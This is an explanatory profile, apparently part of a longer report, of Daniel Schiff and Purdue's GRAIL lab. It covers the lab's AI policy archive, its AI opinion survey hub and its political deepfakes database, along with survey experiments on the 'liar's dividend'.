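Schiff has written less about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. In the federal documents he coded, artificial general intelligence came up too rarely for him to include it among the main policy problems. He was one of 29 authors of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in February 2026. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue that many groups are trying to improve how developers manage these risks, but that without a systematic list of unsolved problems they may duplicate one another's work or give conflicting advice. Schiff also spoke at a workshop on the subject at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. He is listed 26th among the authors, so the paper is a poor guide to his own views, such as which problems he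 considers most urgent.

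## What is GRAIL, and what has it produced?

Schiff wrote two of his three dissertation studies alone, but since 2022 he has done much of his research with colleagues and students at the Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL). GRAIL is part of Purdue's political science department and describes itself as a nonprofit research center. It is unrelated to the cancer-testing company of the same name.

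### Founders, faculty and money

Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff founded the lab in 2022. In Purdue University's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands*, Daniel says that most academic think tanks on AI were studying security, international relations or the technology itself, and that the two of them wanted to look more broadly at AI's social, ethical and political effects. The lab mainly studies domestic subjects, such as education, criminal justice, misinformation and work.

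GRAIL probably started slowly, because in its first year Daniel was working at JPMorgan Chase and Kaylyn was a postdoctoral researcher at Yale. By early 2024 it had more than 40 faculty members, students and affiliates from six universities, and about 15 projects besides its archive of AI laws. That year it joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and civil society organizations that the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up.

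Kaylyn worked as a schoolteacher and administrator before earning a PhD in political science at Emory University. According to GRAIL's *Kaylyn J. Schiff*, she studies how citizens share information with government and what makes officials respond. Her dissertation, *The Digital Citizen*, was about how technology affects both. It won the American Political Science Association's 2023 award for the best dissertation in public administration.

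GRAIL's *People* page describes Daniel's subject as the governance of AI through policy and industry, and Kaylyn's as the effects of new technology on government and society, including policing. But they write many of their papers together and share first authorship on several. The experiment with state legislators combined their interests because it was about both AI policy and what officials respond to.

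The other core faculty members are Tyler Girard, a political scientist who studies the political economy of digital technology, and J.P. Messina, a philosopher who has written on free speech and private censorship. Affiliates at other universities include Stephanie Kelley, who interviewed AI ethics auditors with Daniel, and Luisa Nazareno, who studies technology and work.

The largest grant on Daniel Schiff's CV is $972,000 from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, for work on police leadership and accountability. A quarter of it goes to Purdue, according to GRAIL's *Industry and Civil Society Engagement*. The National Science Foundation is giving $210,000 for a study of how research on AI and jobs changes people's beliefs and the regulations they want. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, gave $184,374 for work on police data.

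The projects on deepfakes and public opinion have far less funding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gave $5,000 for the deepfakes database, and Purdue's College of Liberal Arts gave $25,000 for AI SHARE. These collections depend heavily on students. The home page of Daniel Schiff's website, *Daniel S. Schiff*, names 31 contributors to the deepfakes database, 26 to AGORA and 23 to AI SHARE. The work is good training for the students, but a collection may be hard to keep consistent and up to date when its coders keep changing.

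### Laws and public opinion

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a collection of AI laws and policies that GRAIL builds with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Purdue University says AGORA aims to organize and analyze national, state and local legislation in the United States so that researchers can compare policies. Kaylyn says the lab wants to archive decisions about AI and "see what consequences come from them." Finding those consequences is much harder than archiving the decisions, because it takes data on enforcement and on the organizations each law covers, not just the text of the law.

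In 2024 the Schiffs and doctoral student Ogadinma Enwereazu presented an analysis of national AI policymaking based on a "novel, comprehensive resource of policy instruments," presumably AGORA. A shared archive makes such research easier to check, which would have helped with the 63 federal documents Daniel coded alone for an earlier study.

Students also write short policy briefs for AI Policy Corner, a Montreal AI Ethics Institute series that reaches more than 17,000 subscribers. All nine writers Schiff lists also worked on AGORA.

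AI SHARE, the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange, collects survey data on public attitudes to AI. The lab works on it with the University of Pennsylvania and other partners. Poll answers can depend heavily on wording, so a collection of many polls helps show which results hold across different questions. The collection should also be a better guide to public opinion than the #AI posts on Twitter Daniel once used.

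In 2025 both Schiffs, two other researchers from the project, and two colleagues published a review titled "What Does the Public Think About AI?" They also wrote a piece for the Brookings Institution on what public attitudes mean for AI governance.

Daniel has also studied what people know about AI. With Hornberger, Bewersdorff and Nerdel, he compared the AI literacy of university students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and developed a short test of it. A test is useful because people can be confident about AI without knowing much about it. In another article, they examined students' confidence about AI and how it relates to their knowledge, attitudes, interest and use of AI. Google Research supported the three-country work with $5,000.

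The policing research, with Ian Adams, Josh McCrain and Scott Mourtgos, is only partly about AI. The group used a survey experiment to study how institutional factors influence citizens' views of AI in policing. In other experiments, they tested what makes police executives support civilian oversight, in which people outside a police department review its conduct, and whether this oversight makes the police more legitimate in the public's eyes. The article on legitimacy won a 2025 best paper award from the American Political Science Association's public policy section. The lab also has a newer project on AI and surveillance in local police departments, which connects the research to oversight policy.

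### The deepfakes database

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database includes both deepfakes and "cheapfakes". Some deepfakes swap one person's face for another's, while others show a scene generated entirely by AI. A cheapfake is a cruder fake made with ordinary editing, or a real clip taken out of context.

Christina Walker, then a doctoral student at Purdue and now an assistant professor at the University of Georgia, created the database with the Schiffs. In *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024), they point out that many deepfake studies take place in laboratories, with fakes the researchers made themselves. The three wanted a record of fakes that had reached the public. Collection began in June 2023, and the entries go back to 2017.

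Coders start with news reports about a prominent deepfake and follow the links to other articles and posts. They then fill in each entry by hand, recording:

- the image or video itself, with its views, likes, comments and shares;
- who made it, who shared it, whom it targets and whether the target responded;
- whether the person sharing it presented it as real, whether anyone has verified it, and any visible flaws, such as extra fingers;
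- its apparent purpose, such as satire or damaging someone's reputation;
- the events around it, such as an election, scandal or war;
- the harm it depicts, and any real harm that news reports link to it;
- the policy area, the issue frame and the story, including who appears as the hero and the villain.

The harm a deepfake depicts can differ from the harm it causes. A fake image of a bombing at the Pentagon depicted violence, but it caused financial harm when US share prices dipped. Most cases are less clear. Walker and the Schiffs say that coding a fake's purpose involves "subjectivity and inference," and acknowledge that one deepfake's effects are hard to separate from those of everything else people see.

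The team also deliberately limited the database's scope, starting with images and videos, mostly from the United States and in English, and leaving out audio and the most inflammatory sexual and violent material.

Schonauer (2026), citing *The Guardian* in *Political Deepfakes Are Growing in Influence*, reports that by April 2026 the lab had cataloged more than 1,000 English-language posts since the start of 2025 alone. Schonauer takes this as evidence of a dramatic increase. There probably has been one, because the tools have become much better and easier to use, but the count also rises when journalists pay more attention to deepfakes or the lab recruits more coders.

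The database paper won the first AI Incidents and Best Practices Paper Award from Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, according to the university's *Tracking Political Deepfakes*. The team presented the paper at a conference on applications of AI, whose papers appear in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference. One entry in Daniel's CV lists the award as a prize from a center at Northwestern. Another calls it "Best Paper Award, AAAI 2024," though it was narrower than a best paper award for the whole of AAAI.

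In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) used the database to study the 2024 US presidential election. They sorted a sample of 70 deepfakes by whether each was realistic and whether it flattered its subject. They use "deepfake" more loosely than usual, since most of the sample was too unrealistic to deceive anyone.

| | Flattering | Damaging |
|---|---|---|
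| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

Many of the unrealistic images showed a candidate as a hero or a film villain. Several used P'Nut, an internet-famous squirrel that officials had put down, to rally support for Donald Trump. Wack and colleagues argue that such images work through humor and emotion rather than deception, so policies aimed only at detecting fakes will miss much of their effect. Daniel made a similar point to *The Guardian*, in remarks quoted in Briefly's *They feel true*: "We are blending the lines between political cartoons and reality."

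This usefully corrects the idea that political deepfakes are mostly forged scandals. But about a fifth of the sample was realistic, and a convincing video of a speech a candidate never gave is also deceptive, even if it is flattering. The best forgeries are also the least likely to enter the database, because somebody has to notice a fake before a coder can record it. Wack and colleagues report that newer AI tools were no more likely than older editing methods to have been used for the realistic, damaging fakes, but there were only about eight of those, too few to say much about how people made them.

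### The liar's dividend

Before they had a lab, the Schiffs began studying how deepfakes could help politicians dismiss real videos and stories. If voters know that anyone can fake a video, a politician caught doing something embarrassing can claim that the evidence is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a claim the "liar's dividend." In 2017, for example, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos."

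Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested whether this works in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults.

| Study | Date | Respondents | Form of the scandal | Politician's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence or a claim of misinformation |
| 2 | April 2021 | 2,518 | Text | The same, with a fact-check for some respondents |
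| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | An apology, a simple denial or a claim of misinformation |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | The same as in Study 1 |
| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence or a claim of misinformation |

The scandals were real and involved offensive or embarrassing remarks by two Democrats and two Republicans, all out of office. The researchers wrote the responses themselves and told participants so afterwards.

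They tested two kinds of false claim. In one, the politician sowed doubt by saying that "you can't know what's true these days." In the other, the politician rallied supporters by blaming opponents for a misleading attack.

In Study 1, participants assigned to a text story and a claim that sowed doubt read what one of the four politicians had said, then the politician's statement that the story was false. They then answered whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them, and donate. The researchers combined each participant's answers into a single score and compared these scores with those of people who had read the same kind of story but no response.

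Of those who read no response, 44% said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either kind of false claim. The next table shows the change in the combined score in the two main studies, in standard deviations. By the convention the researchers use, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.2 is a medium one.

| | Study 1 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, sowing doubt | 0.19 | 0.24 |
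| Text, rallying supporters | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, sowing doubt | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video, rallying supporters | Not significant | 0.14 |

Rallying and doubt both worked on people regardless of party, although the researchers had expected rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party and doubt mainly on independents. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other party. The gain in the politician's own party probably matters more politically. On average, people there moved from neutral to supportive, while those in the other party moved from strong to ordinary opposition, which would not win many votes.

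It is less clear why the claims work. Studies 1, 2 and 4 found no significant change in whether people believed the story, which would have been the obvious explanation. The researchers thought their questions might have been ambiguous, since "I believe the story" could refer to the scandal or to the politician's version of it. In Study 5 they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Agreement was 44% among people who read no response, 36% after a claim that sowed doubt and 35% after one that rallied supporters.

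The new question is better, but the researchers had planned a different main measure for Study 5 and switched to this one later. They call the evidence on belief mixed. Some people may believe the story and still like a politician who fights back. The claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, perhaps because only 23% to 33% of people who read no claim trusted the media.

In Study 3, claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologizing did, but only 0.06 more than a simple denial did, a difference that could easily be chance. Politicians were denying scandals long before deepfakes, so the dividend may mostly be the benefit that denial already brought them. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also work better now that people distrust so much of what they read. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

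The failure against video is more encouraging. People tend to believe what they see, so the researchers suggest using video evidence to hold politicians accountable. But for the same reason, a politician who is the victim of a real deepfake may struggle to convince people that it is fake. The comparison with text was also not quite even, because politicians in the video condition called the clip a deepfake, which implies that somebody made the effort to fake it, while those in the text condition only had to say the story was false.

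The one success against video, in Study 4, has several possible explanations. The study took place just after the 2022 midterms, when partisan feeling was high, and its respondents came from a different survey company. The share who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in Study 1 to 8% in Study 4.

Fact-checking may remove the gain in support, which disappeared in Study 2 among people who saw a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, and De Kleer (2024), in *Cry “Fake News” and Gain Support*, report that fact-checking can eliminate the dividend. The evidence is limited, because the gain in the Study 2 test was only 0.08 standard deviations before the fact-check and barely significant. Participants also saw the correction immediately, which rarely happens in real life.

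In all five studies, people read the scandal and the response almost together, so the experiments may overstate the effect of a denial that comes days later. On the other hand, the main results include people who weren't paying attention, and the effects were often larger among those who were. The researchers don't know whether the results would hold for politicians in office or for scandals more serious than offensive remarks.

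The result about video is the most likely to be out of date, because the last experiments took place in November 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available. In 2026, AI-made footage is an ordinary part of US campaigns. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, note that many of the ads do not disclose their use of AI. Voters also cannot count on AI to tell them what is real. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

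Both findings give voters more reason to doubt a real video and a lying politician a better chance of being believed, though neither measures the liar's dividend. Repeating Study 4 today would help show how much has changed. Walker, Bueno and the Schiffs have also been studying whether labels on deepfakes work, and have given talks on the subject titled "Watering Down Watermarks."
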